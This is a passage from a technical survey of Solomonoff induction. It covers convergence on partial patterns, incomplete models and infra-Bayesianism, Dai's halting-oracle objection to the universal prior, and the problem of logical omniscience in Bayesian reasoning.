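Lattimore and colleagues proved this for patterns in general. A pattern here is a computable rule that, after each history, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If all the rule's predictions are correct, the probability that normalised M gives to the predicted bits converges to 1, whatever the other bits are.

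The proof considers the programs that print a wrong bit at a position where the rule determines the bit. Cutting off each such program's output just after its first wrong bit turns it into a program that prints one finite string and halts. Flipping the last bit of a string changes the probability that a halting program prints it by at most a constant factor. The wrong continuation's probability is therefore at most a constant times the probability that halting programs give to the right one. Along any infinite sequence, the halting programs' share of M goes to zero, so the wrong bit's share does too.

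The last step relied on an unpublished result, which Lattimore and colleagues cited as a private communication from four other mathematicians. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could not find a public version. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, they instead proved bounds on the errors directly by analysing a game in which one player spreads probability over strings and the other tries to keep up.

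If a program of k bits decides which strings fit the pattern, the squared errors on the selected bits have a finite sum, with a bound that grows roughly like 4^k. For some patterns, however, the sum of the unsquared errors has no fixed bound, and on suitable strings of N bits it is at least of the order of log N, apart from a smaller factor. This rules out a bound proportional to the rule's complexity, which Lattimore and colleagues had thought might hold.

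Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtained a much better result for classification. If the classifier runs within a fixed computable time limit, the bound on the squared errors grows only about as fast as k³, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their example is telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic probability law for films would be very complex, so the usual convergence theorem gives only a weak guarantee.

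A variant of M takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. The sum of its plain errors is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. The argument behind the regret bound then applies to the labels alone, so good predictions of the inputs cannot offset bad predictions of the labels. Using this variant requires knowing in advance which parts of the data are labels, whereas normalised M finds the pattern without this information.

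Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens if the rule may run forever instead of explicitly abstaining. For example, a rule could predict a 1 for each program that halts and never return an answer for the others. They suspect that their theorem fails for such rules.

### Random sequences on which M does not converge

By Solomonoff's theorem, M converges with probability 1, so it may still fail to converge on some sequences. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, showed that even a random sequence can be an exception. For some universal version of M, there is a sequence that passes every algorithmic test for fair coin flips, but on which M's forecasts do not converge to 1/2.

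Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, explains the idea with Chaitin's constant, Ω. Suppose a forecaster expects the digits of a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and Ω, but the data are the digits of Ω itself. When the next digit is 0, a 1 would put the number above Ω, so the forecaster is certain of the 0. When it is 1, both digits are possible, and the forecaster gives the 1 a probability below 1/2. A universal version of M that gives this forecaster enough weight keeps giving many of the 0s a probability well above 1/2. In Hutter and Muchnik's own construction, M gives the actual bit a probability of at least 2/3 at a fixed fraction of the steps.

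So even for a single orb, M need not assign probability 1/2 to each outcome at every step. Only its total loss has to match that of a fair-coin predictor, because its gains on the 0s offset its losses on the 1s.

Hutter and Muchnik did not know whether a better choice of universal mixture would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter later proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that no universal mixture converges on all random sequences. Other predictors do, and Hutter and Muchnik built one by averaging over a narrower class, which contains the computable measures and some functions that behave almost like measures up to a certain length and are zero afterwards. This predictor does not dominate everything that M dominates.

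Milovanov's alternative predicts from a single computable law Q, chosen again after each bit to minimise 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x). The first term penalises complex laws, and the second measures how badly Q fits the data x. It converges on every random sequence, but its proved bound on the expected squared error grows like K(μ) · 2^(1.5 K(μ)), while Solomonoff's grows only in proportion to K(μ).

Like uncomputable starting conditions in physics, these exceptional sequences matter only if something other than chance selects them, as with an orb that emits Ω.

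### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The copied-bit pattern is hard to express as a hypothesis in M's mixture because each hypothesis there assigns probabilities to all the bits, and the pattern implies nothing about the odd ones. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proposed hypotheses that describe only part of an environment. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability laws, meaning that any weighted average of laws in the set is also in the set. For the copied-bit pattern, the set contains every law under which each even bit equals the one before it, whatever probabilities the law gives the odd bits.

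Incomplete models combine ordinary probability with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which some questions have no assigned probabilities. Kosoy gives the example of a noisy sensor that reports 0, 1 or 2. With probability 0.3, it reports one of the three at random, regardless of the true state. Each report therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever process the sensor is observing. An incomplete model can include this constraint without describing the process. Several incomplete models can be true of the same environment, since one may constrain the sensor and another the copied bits.

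Kosoy's main theorem covers any countable list of incomplete models that meets some technical conditions. For each such list, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to any model on the list that contains the true law. This holds even if an adversary chooses the true law from within the model and makes the unconstrained bits depend on the forecasts. The theorem also covers forecasts of several future observations at once, but the user must decide beforehand how much weight to give the more distant future.

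The forecaster works like a betting market. Imaginary gamblers bet against its probabilities, and it sets those probabilities so that the gamblers cannot profit as a group. As with reflective oracles, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist. For each incomplete model, some gamblers place bets that make money if the model is true and the forecasts violate it. No gambler can profit without limit, so the violations must die out. Kosoy adapted this method from logical induction, a theory of uncertainty about mathematics.

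The theorem guarantees good forecasts but gives no rule for acting on them. Incomplete models later became the hypotheses of *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision-making that their inventor and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each plan by its lowest expected payoff under any law in the set. Suppose the agent knows only that the next bit is 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. A ticket that pays 1 if the bit is 1 is worth at least 0.4, so the agent buys it at 0.35 but not at 0.5. It also refuses to pay 0.5 for a ticket on 0, which might be worth only 0.3. An agent with a single probability for the bit would be willing to buy at least one of the two tickets at 0.5.

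Learning is harder in this setting because an agent that simply conditions every law in the set on what it has seen may abandon a plan that was best by its own standard at the start. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by also recording how probable each law made the observations and how well the agent's plan would have done under that law if events had gone differently.

An agent of this kind can have a useful hypothesis about a world that contains something too complex for it to model, such as another agent like itself. But it plans pessimistically, as if the unmodelled part of the world were hostile. This works better in a game against an opponent than in an indifferent environment.

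### Partial rules for a reflective predictor

Kosoy's forecaster is a special construction, not a form of Solomonoff induction. Kusum proved a related result for the reflective version of M, whose hypotheses are machines that consult a shared reflective oracle and can therefore use the predictor's own forecasts. Each partial rule in this theorem gives computable lower and upper bounds, l(x) and u(x), on the probability that the next bit is 1 after each history x. The copied-bit rule sets both bounds equal to the previous bit at even positions, and sets them to 0 and 1 at odd positions, which leaves those bits unconstrained.

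Let d(t) be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to the permitted interval, or zero if the forecast lies inside it. If the true law respects the bounds, then, whether or not that law is computable,

E[d(1)² + d(2)² + d(3)² + …] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) · (ln 2)/2,

where E is the expected value under the true law, K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program for the two bounds, and C is a constant. This has the same form as Solomonoff's theorem, but the complexity of the partial rule replaces that of the whole environment. Bounds with a 100-bit description therefore give the same limit on errors as a 100-bit law does in that theorem, apart from the constants, however complex the rest of the data may be.

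The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself. The copy keeps each forecast that lies inside the interval and moves any other forecast to the nearest end. For example, if the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the copy changes a forecast of 0.5 to 0.6.

1. The copy needs only the predictor's forecasts and a program for the bounds. A machine with the oracle can obtain both, so the copy is one of the predictor's own hypotheses, and the predictor's regret against it has a fixed limit.
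2. Where the two forecasts agree, they have the same loss.
3. Where they differ, the true probability lies inside the interval. The copy's expected loss is then lower by at least 2d(t)², measured in natural-log units.
4. The sum of these differences cannot exceed the limit on regret, which gives the theorem.

The second step removes the problem that makes ordinary M fail on copied bits. M's losses on the even bits could be offset by gains on the odd bits, because the competing predictor treated the odd bits as coin flips and M could predict them better. The corrected copy makes the same forecasts on the odd bits as the reflective predictor, so the reflective predictor has no gains there to offset its losses. It therefore learns that the two orbs agree.

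The theorem also covers probabilistic rules. Suppose each even bit copies the one before it with probability 0.9, and the odd bits follow no computable law. The rule then fixes an exact probability at each even position, so the two ends of the interval are equal. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor's forecasts at those positions converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1. An extension covers computable constraints on any fixed number of future bits.

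Another of Kusum's results is that the reflective predictor is *calibrated* on every sequence. If it keeps making forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, the long-run frequency of 1s on those occasions ends up within that range or arbitrarily close to it. (The exact statement gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range.) If the frequency stayed too high, a predictor that made the same forecasts but raised these ones slightly would outperform it by a margin that grows without limit, contradicting the regret bound. Calibration is weaker than accuracy, since a forecaster who always says 1/2 is calibrated on the sequence 0101….

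Kusum's theorem covers a narrower kind of constraint than Kosoy's but gives an explicit bound on the errors. It does not carry over directly to ordinary M. M's forecasts are only limit computable, so a rival that copies them on some bits and corrects them on others may not belong to M's hypothesis class. Kusum's result also leaves open an earlier question from Lattimore and colleagues about whether normalised M also learns rules that involve chance when the rest of the data are arbitrary.

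## Whether a prior must be able to believe in a halting oracle

M predicts uncomputable data as well as any computable method does, up to a constant, but none of its hypotheses describes an uncomputable source. In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), Dai argues that M therefore fails as a formal account of induction, however well it predicts. Dai still regards the matter as open and lists Solomonoff induction in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), which adds no new argument.

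### The aliens' box

Dai imagines that aliens offer to sell us sealed boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes, and many people want to buy a box. But an AI that uses Solomonoff's prior blocks the sale, because it gives halting oracles a probability of zero and therefore concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

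The objection has three premises:

1. After enough correct answers, a reasonable person could come to believe that the box is a halting oracle.
2. M gives this hypothesis no weight, and no amount of data can raise a weight of zero.
3. A correct formalisation of induction should be able to reach any belief that a reasonable person could reach by induction.

The premise about M needs care because M assigns probabilities to data, not to statements about boxes. If the scientists ask about every program in a fixed order, the correct answers form an infinite sequence that no program can print. M's probability that the first n answers are all correct is positive for every n but shrinks to zero as n grows, so M in effect assigns probability 1 to the box eventually making a mistake.

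The probability shrinks slowly, however. To reconstruct the correct answers for the first n programs, a program needs only n and the number of them that halt. It can run them all until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. Each number takes about log₂ n bits, so M gives the correct record a probability of at least about 1/n², ignoring smaller factors. Over a million questions, M's total loss is at most about 40 bits, plus smaller terms, compared with a million bits for guessing by coin flip. Dai's AI is therefore wrong to attribute the record to chance, because its own prior predicts the box's answers very well.

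The premise about the reasonable person depends on how well anyone could test the box. Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, asked what would happen if the aliens had found a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A reply in the same thread suggested building hard problems around solutions that the testers already know. A box that passed these tests would be a powerful problem solver but might not be an oracle.

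For example, an impostor might answer "halts" only if it finds a proof of halting, in some formal system, that is shorter than an enormous limit. A tester who guessed the system and the limit could expose the impostor with a program that searches all proofs up to the limit, runs forever if it finds a proof that it will itself halt, and otherwise halts. If the system proves only truths, this program halts, but no proof within the limit shows it. The impostor therefore answers "never halts", which the tester knows is wrong. She can rule out such impostors one at a time but never all of them, so her belief in the oracle has to rest partly on the oracle's simplicity.

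### Bets on the box's answers

Someone who believes in the box can use its answers to bet on what programs will do.

| Bet | Believer's view | What running the program can show |
|---|---|---|
| A program that the box says never halts will still be running after a billion steps | Almost certain | Settles the bet |
| A program that the box says halts will do so within a billion steps | Unsure | Settles the bet |
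| A program that the box says halts will halt eventually | Almost certain | Can prove her right, but never wrong |
| A program that the box says never halts will run forever | Almost certain | Can prove her wrong, but never right |
| The box is right about every program | Likely | Can prove her wrong, but never right |

The believer is unsure whether a program will halt within a billion steps because the box's answer does not include how long the program will take. For the same reason, nobody could expose a fraudulent box that always answered "halts" just by running programs, since any program still running might halt later. Testers would have to include programs they can prove run forever.

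A comment on Dai (2012), *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, describes a strategy for the bets that get settled. At every step, the strategy assigns halting a probability of zero if the box outputs "never halts" and a small positive probability if it outputs "halts". It mixes these forecasts with those of a fallback method, in case the box is a fraud. The strategy is computable, so M contains it, and by the regret bound M's total loss exceeds the believer's by at most a constant.

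M also learns to rely on the box fairly quickly. Suppose that the instruction to rely on it adds 100 bits to a forecasting program. Each time the box correctly rules out a halt to which the original program assigned probability 1/2, the longer version gains one bit on the original, doubling its relative weight. After 100 such cases the two versions have equal weight, and after 120 the longer version has about a million times more.

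The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the general form of this reply in an email discussion that began with Dai (2009), *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. He treated M as a pool of reasoning methods, which may include reasoning about uncomputable things. Dai agreed that believing in uncomputable physics would not help a computable person beat M in a prediction game.

### From forecasts to decisions

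Dai then asked whether good forecasts guarantee good decisions. Suppose players guess each bit of a sequence, winning a point if they are right and losing one if they are wrong, and each bit is the opposite of the one M considers more likely. A player who follows M loses every round, while at least one of the strategies "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" is right at least half the time.

*Does Solomonoff always win?* (2011), by the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, compares this game of forced guesses with two others. If players state probabilities and receive a logarithmic score, the regret bound limits how far M can fall behind. If they bet part of their money at even odds, the computable player ends up with at most a constant multiple of M's money. M can fall further and further behind only in the game of forced guesses.

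Yudkowsky expected M's forecasts on such a sequence to approach 1/2, and the regret bound shows that they do. M gives every bit that arrives a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per step, while a fair-coin predictor loses exactly one. M's total excess loss is bounded, so the excess per step must shrink to zero. Under the rules of the game, however, M loses a point even when it gives the wrong bit only a slightly higher probability. Any other fixed way of guessing also loses to some sequence. A comment on cousin_it's post suggests choosing guesses at random from a weighted pool of computable strategies. The average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero, provided that the sequence does not depend on the random draws.

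Yudkowsky asked for an example without an adversary, and Dai offered one based on the *busy beaver* numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. The data consist of BB(1) 1s followed by a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, then BB(4) 1s and a 0, and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 always pays 2^(−100), and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0. Someone who recognises the sequence always bets on 1, since the next 0 is extremely far away and she can't tell where. A player who relies on M sometimes bets on 0 at places that are easy to describe, such as twice the length of the last run, and wins nothing on those bets.

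The losses from these mistakes add up without limit, but they are tiny compared with the winnings. The hypothesis that only 1s follow the nth 0 takes roughly log₂ n bits to specify, which limits how often M can wrongly predict a 0. The loss per run therefore grows no faster than about log n, while the winnings grow faster than any computable function. Dai also described a version with shorter runs that puts each 0 at the first place too complex for M's player to bet on, so this sequence is also designed to defeat M.

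Choices with permanent consequences are a more serious problem. In another example from the comments on cousin_it's post, a player picks +1 or −1, the environment then picks +1 or −1, and the product is the player's payoff in every later round. Whatever probabilities the player uses, some environment makes the expected payoff zero or negative forever, while a simple rule would have gained a point every round, so no regret bound can cover all such cases. Buying the aliens' box might be a choice of this kind, so we can't conclude from M's accuracy as a predictor that an agent using it would use a real oracle as well as a person would.

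### Beliefs that no observation settles

Suppose the believer gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the box is right about every program. To be coherent, she must give each next correct answer a probability of at least 0.9, as long as the box has been right so far. She cannot calculate these forecasts, because she does not know which answers are correct. If she makes her forecasts with a program that computes a probability law, that law gives the entire correct record a probability of zero, just as M does. She therefore believes in the box without knowing what that belief implies. M cannot represent this combination, because it treats every consequence of its hypotheses as known.

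Dai pointed out that such a person can still act on probabilities she cannot calculate. If she gives an event a probability of 1/BB(100), and a ticket pays BB(101) if it happens, she knows the ticket is worth more than 1 without knowing either number. The researcher Abram Demski suggested treating such beliefs as *incompletely specified* probabilities, about which the reasoner can prove some facts but not others.

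Someone who could calculate M exactly would not need the box. M(0) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with 0, and any program can be altered so that it prints a 0 when it halts. The digits of M(0) therefore reveal which programs halt, much as the digits of Ω do. This person could check every answer the box gave and find it correct, yet M would still assign zero probability to the box being right forever. This supports Dai, because M's user would know that the answers were correct but could not express the obvious explanation for them.

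The missing belief can matter to someone whose goals concern the world, not just her future data. Suppose she is about to launch a probe that will soon be out of contact, and she wants its program to run forever. According to the box, program A never halts and program B halts only after contact is lost. She has a good reason to choose A, although nothing she later observes will depend on the choice. M compares hypotheses only by their programs' lengths and the data they print, so it treats two programs of equal length that print her data as equally good, even if one describes a probe that stops and the other a probe that keeps running. To act on her goal, she needs hypotheses that specify which part of their computation represents the probe.

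Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, proposes measuring such beliefs with bets. In one bet, a happy planet appears somewhere far away if the box is an oracle. The believer's probability that it is an oracle is the p at which she would be equally willing to have the planet appear with a random chance of p instead. Matolcsi finds that this method fails for more abstract questions. If the question is whether we live in a simulation, for instance, it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside it. Matolcsi also thinks that Dai's problem affects every formal prior, and doubts that defining probability by one is useful.

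A commenter on Matolcsi's essay suspects that basing the prior on machines with a halting oracle would hardly change anyone's probabilities, given what we have observed so far. That seems plausible, but the person in Dai's story has observed something quite different from what we have.

### Priors over stronger logics

One could try to repair M by weighting hypotheses by the length of their definitions instead of their programs. Dai proposed this before 2005, with set theory as the language. If the alphabet has n symbols, each description of length l adds n^(−l) to the weight of the object it describes. The descriptions need a code in which none is the beginning of another, or the weights would add up to infinity. A halting oracle has a short definition in set theory, so it gets a positive weight.

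Yudkowsky favoured a similar prior based on *second-order logic*. A first-order statement about arithmetic can refer to all numbers, while a second-order statement can also refer to all sets of numbers. The first-order axioms of arithmetic don't fully define what it means for a machine never to halt, because they are also true of structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A machine that never halts at an ordinary step might halt at one of these. The dialogue *Second-Order Logic* gives the example of a machine that searches for a contradiction in those axioms. The second-order axioms rule out the extra numbers and imply that the machine runs forever. A sceptic in the dialogue replies that another first-order theory, such as set theory, might make the same prediction.

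Dai's general argument against all such priors uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently strong formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, one could write a sentence in it equivalent to "this sentence is not true". Suppose the aliens offer a device that correctly labels every sentence of the prior's own language as true or false. The language cannot define this device, so the prior gives it no weight, while a person would give it at least a small probability. A richer language can define the device, but not a similar one for its own sentences. Giving M's hypotheses stronger and stronger oracles leads to the same problem.

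Yudkowsky objected that such a device could not exist, since someone could ask it about its own answers. Dai correctly replied that the device only has to judge sentences of the original language, which need not be able to describe it. An ordinary halting oracle is possible for the same reason, since it does not answer questions about programs that consult it.

Yudkowsky had a better reply to Dai's more ambitious request for a method that assigns positive probability to a truth device for *any* formal language. He pointed out that no language in the collection "any" refers to can define truth for the whole collection. Dai agreed that the difficulty extends beyond Solomonoff induction, but still wanted either such a method or a principled reason to assign some of these devices zero probability.

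The argument from Tarski's theorem shows that a prior over one fixed language leaves out a part of human reasoning, inventing new concepts and then forming hypotheses with them. When we take the aliens' device seriously, we describe it in a richer language than the one whose sentences it evaluates. The argument does not show that people have a prior that no formal method could match. All the hypotheses that anyone could state in a finite number of symbols form a countable set, so some prior gives each of them a positive weight, although nobody can define that prior in the language of the hypotheses.

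A prior over second-order logic would also be much further from computable than M. The truths of second-order arithmetic lie beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so no algorithm's guesses could converge on them all. Even the meaning of such a prior is open to dispute. The *continuum hypothesis* says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. One commenter asked whether the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1" would add weight to 0 or to 1. Dai answered that it adds weight to whichever is correct under the standard interpretation, although no known proof system can determine which. Dai compared this with deciding whether to look for a fast algorithm without knowing whether one exists, and suggested that a theory of mathematical uncertainty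 might handle both.

### The least object that a prior neglects

Dai's other general argument adapts Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number not definable in fewer than eleven words" seems to define that number in ten words. For any prior P over numbers, let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Since x has a short description, a prior that favours simplicity should not give it such a tiny probability. But P does, by the definition of x, so P is not the right prior.

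Several commenters replied that the description of x includes a description of P, so it may not be short. This reply doesn't work for M, which can be defined in a few lines. Others replied that M gives extra weight only to descriptions from which a program can produce the object. If P is computable, a program can find x by checking numbers in turn, and the argument becomes another version of Putnam's. If P is M, no general method can confirm that a number's probability will stay below the threshold, so M does not violate its own standard of simplicity. Dai objects that this standard is too narrow, because a short definition should count even if nobody can compute what it defines.

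Dai also gave a version that does not mention simplicity. For each n, Dai takes the smallest number to which P gives a probability of less than 1/3^^^n, gives it 1/3^n instead, and then scales the rest of P so that the total is 1. At these numbers, the new prior exceeds P by a factor that grows without limit, so P does not dominate it, although a slightly richer language than P's can define it. The argument is valid, but it is again a diagonal argument, with definitions in place of programs.

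The original version relies more on intuition, which is easier to examine with smaller numbers. Suppose that P gives each number k = 1, 2, 3, … a probability of 1/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1, and the smallest number with a probability below one in a million is 1,000. Someone who has not worked this out might give a probability of 1/1,000 to a machine displaying "the smallest number to which P gives less than one in a million", but less than one in a million to the machine displaying 1,000. Once she does the calculation, she sees that these are the same event, so she has to change one of the probabilities. If she raises the probability of 1,000 to 1/1,000 and scales down the others, 1,001 becomes the smallest number to which her new prior gives less than one in a million.

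So the intuition that a short description deserves a reasonable probability conflicts with P only for someone who knows which number the description picks out. Anyone else can hold both probabilities without conflict. This is a case of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows.

Dai replied to the commenters that uncomputable physics might allow somebody to build a device that finds x and shows it to us, and that nobody can rule this out. But if a reasoner with prior P gives this a probability of 1/1,000 and knows what x is, then x has a probability of at least 1/1,000, which contradicts its definition. A reasoner who knows every consequence of its own beliefs must therefore consider such a device almost impossible, while one who cannot work out x can take the possibility seriously.

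## What Solomonoff induction takes as known about mathematics

Someone who cannot yet tell which number a definition picks out may reasonably divide her belief among several numbers. M cannot represent this kind of doubt, because its definition assumes *logical omniscience*, which means that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Solomonoff induction inherits this assumption from ordinary probability theory, where there is an argument for it.

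### The sure-loss argument

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, and often measure it by a price. If Ann gives a statement a probability of 0.9, she will buy or sell a ticket for 0.9 if it pays 1 when the statement is true. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* calls beliefs *coherent* if no series of bets at such prices would lose money in every possible state of the world. If Ann prices "it will rain" and "it will not rain" at 0.6 each, she will pay 1.2 for two tickets that together pay exactly 1, so her beliefs are incoherent. Her beliefs are coherent only if her prices obey the rules of probability.

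The same argument applies to arithmetic. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 0.9 to the statement that 17 × 19 = 323. She will sell for 0.9 a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true, and she will lose 0.1 in every possible state, because the product is 323 in all of them. A coherent person must therefore give every logical truth probability 1, however hard it is to prove. In 1990 such a person would have been certain of Fermat's last theorem, although Andrew Wiles did not complete his proof until 1994.

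Coherence allows any degree of doubt about the number of volumes in the Library of Congress, but none about the smallest prime above a million (it is 1,000,003). Garber finds this absurd, because he thinks not knowing the prime is no more irrational than not knowing the number of volumes.

The argument also has less force when the mathematics is hard. A bookmaker who, like Ann, can't calculate a distant digit of π doesn't know whether to buy or sell at her price, so he can't be certain of a profit. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, therefore studies arbitrage, or riskless profit, among traders with limited computing resources. *Logical Induction* bases its standard of good reasoning on a similar weakening of the sure-loss condition.

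The evidence against logical omniscience is indirect. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* points out that "credence" is a theoretical term, so we can't just observe that people have credences below 1 in mathematical truths. We observe someone saying that she doesn't know the 12th digit of π, complaining about her change after miscounting it, or making a stupid move at chess. One could try to explain such behaviour without giving up certainty in logical truths. But someone who has to bet on a digit of π needs a price for the bet whichever explanation is right.

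### A machine with known plans and unknown output

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda on building reliable AI, describes a box with one input chute and two output chutes. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated contraption for doing something simple, which takes a ball and drops it into one of the two outputs. A reasoner may be unsure where the ball will come out because she doesn't know which machine is in the box. She may also be unsure when she has the machine's complete plans, because she can't follow the ball through all its gears and levers, and only this second kind of uncertainty is *logical uncertainty*.

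Ordinary probability theory can represent ignorance of which machine is in the box, but not ignorance of what a known machine does. Suppose the box holds machine A or machine B, with a probability of 1/2 each. Bob has the plans of both. He has worked out that A sends the ball left, but B is too complicated for him, and he thinks its two outputs equally likely. It seems reasonable for him to give "left" a probability of

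1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

The standard theory doesn't allow this. B's plans determine its output, so the last factor must be 0 or 1, and Bob's answer must be 1/2 or 1. Which is correct depends on the calculation he could not do.

M is in the same position, with programs in place of machines. Bloom and Demski observe in *Logical Uncertainty* that a Bayesian has to know what a hypothesis implies to judge how probable it makes the evidence. M scores each program by what it prints, however long that takes, and counts any coin flips as part of the program's input. Any uncertainty in M's forecasts is therefore about which program is producing the data, not about what a given program will print.

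A program can print 0s while it searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and switch to 1s if it finds one. When Levin defined M around 1970, the theorem was unproved, and a mathematician would have given a small probability to this program ever printing a 1. Because the theorem is true, the program contributed nothing to M's probability for any string containing a 1. M assigns probabilities only to strings, not to mathematical statements, but its exact values already depended on whether the theorem was true.

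To give an answer like Bob's 3/4, a reasoner has to treat as possible something that is logically impossible, such as machine B sending the ball the wrong way. Adding such possibilities to the standard theory without other changes causes problems. Bloom and Demski imagine someone who assigns probability 1/2 to each parity of the googolth digit of π (a googol is 10^100). One of the two parities is false, and in logic a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that she will win a billion dollars. By this argument, she has a probability of 1/2 of winning a billion dollars and should pay up to half a billion to take the bet. The argument fails because deriving the billion dollars from the false parity requires first refuting that parity, which means calculating the digit. Anyone who had done so would no longer assign the false parity a probability of 1/2. A theory that allows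 doubt about the digit must therefore also restrict which deductions the reasoner can use.

### Attempts to relax the requirement

The statistician I. J. Good had long held that probabilities can change through thought alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic", and in 1977 he applied the idea to computer chess. The rules of chess determine who would win from any position with perfect play, so an omniscient player's probabilities would all be 0 or 1. A real player's probability of winning goes up and down as she looks further ahead, even though no piece has moved.

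In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory, raised the difficulty against his own system. To comply with the theory, someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it. There is at least a risk of regress, because deciding whether a calculation is worth its cost requires another calculation, which has its own cost.

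Ian Hacking answered him in the same journal issue, proposing to replace logical possibility with what is possible *for a person*, which is roughly whatever she does not know to be false. Ann may then give a digit of π a probability of 1/10, because all ten values are possible as far as she knows. If she works out the digit, she rules out the other nine values and has to change her prices. She is incoherent under Hacking's definition only if she ignores what she has found out, whereas under the old definition she was incoherent from the start.

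In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians can't explain how this evidence supported the theory. If the evidence e is already certain, then P(e) = 1, so P(h | e) = P(h) for any theory h, and e cannot raise the theory's probability. Garber argued that Einstein became more confident because he learned that h entails e. A logically omniscient scientist could not have learned this, because he would have known it as soon as he thought of the theory. Logical omniscience therefore distorts the Bayesian account of empirical science too, which makes it hard to excuse as a harmless idealisation.

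In one model, which follows Good's idea, a scientist who discovers such an entailment should set P(e | h) to 1 and adjust everything else until his beliefs are coherent again. Garber objects that this doesn't determine whether P(h) should rise, fall or stay the same. If P(h) was 0.5 and P(h and e) was 0.3, the scientist could set both to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The model also doesn't help in Einstein's case, because e was already certain, so P(e | h) was 1 before the discovery.

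Garber prefers to treat "h entails e" as another sentence that the scientist can learn. For a particular problem, the scientist writes down only the sentences he cares about, including those about entailment, and counts every way of marking them true or false as a possible state of the world. "h entails e" is false in some of these states, so he can doubt it and still be coherent. Garber also requires that anyone certain of both h and "h entails e" be certain of e, and proves that the scientist can still doubt almost all such entailments.

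With invented numbers, suppose Einstein starts with P(h) = 0.2. He thinks a correct theory of gravity has a probability of 0.6 of yielding Mercury's orbit, and an incorrect one a probability of 0.2. When his calculation succeeds, the theory's probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43.

The increase comes entirely from the choice of 0.6 and 0.2. Garber's rules would also have allowed numbers for which the discovery caused no change or a decrease.

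His reasoner also remains omniscient on a smaller scale, since he must be certain of every statement that is true however one marks the basic sentences true or false. With 300 basic sentences, there are about 10^90 ways to mark them. Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal further limits what a reasoner must know. It represents her deductive capacity by a finite set of sentences and requires coherence only with implications she can prove using sentences from that set. If she has the resources to work with more sentences, she must meet more requirements.

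Philosophers still disagree about how far to relax the requirement of logical omniscience. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, argues that if the possible states include every way a person thinks the world might be, the theory no longer places any constraint on her. His own solution, which goes back to Hacking, holds people to a logical fact only once they know it. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, also builds on Hacking and adds an account of how to update on a newly learned logical fact.

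These theories explain why Ann may give a digit of π a probability of 1/10, but they would mostly let her choose 9/10 as well. Solomonoff's prior does supply specific probabilities, which raises the question of whether M could treat mathematics as one more sequence to predict.

### Mathematics as one more sequence

The digits of π are the easiest case, because a short program prints them. If the program is 500 bits long, M's total loss on the digits is at most about 500 bits, however many there are. A predictor that gives every digit a probability of 1/10 loses 3.3 bits per digit, and has lost more than 500 bits after 151 digits. M soon gives each next digit a probability close to 1, because the sum that defines M includes the program's output as if someone had already run the program.

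The list of which programs halt is harder to learn because no program prints it. M never learns it completely, although it predicts the answers of the aliens' box very well. The program that makes those predictions possible has to wait until a given number of other programs have halted, and the wait can be longer than any computable function of the list's length. M also can't learn anything from the list until somebody supplies the answers, and no algorithm can supply them all.

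Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, expects that most people, if asked for the googolth digit of π and given a day's use of an ordinary computer, would assign each digit a probability of about 1/10. When Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π. Even such a proof would not be enough to justify these probabilities, because the googolth digit is a particular digit, not one drawn at random.

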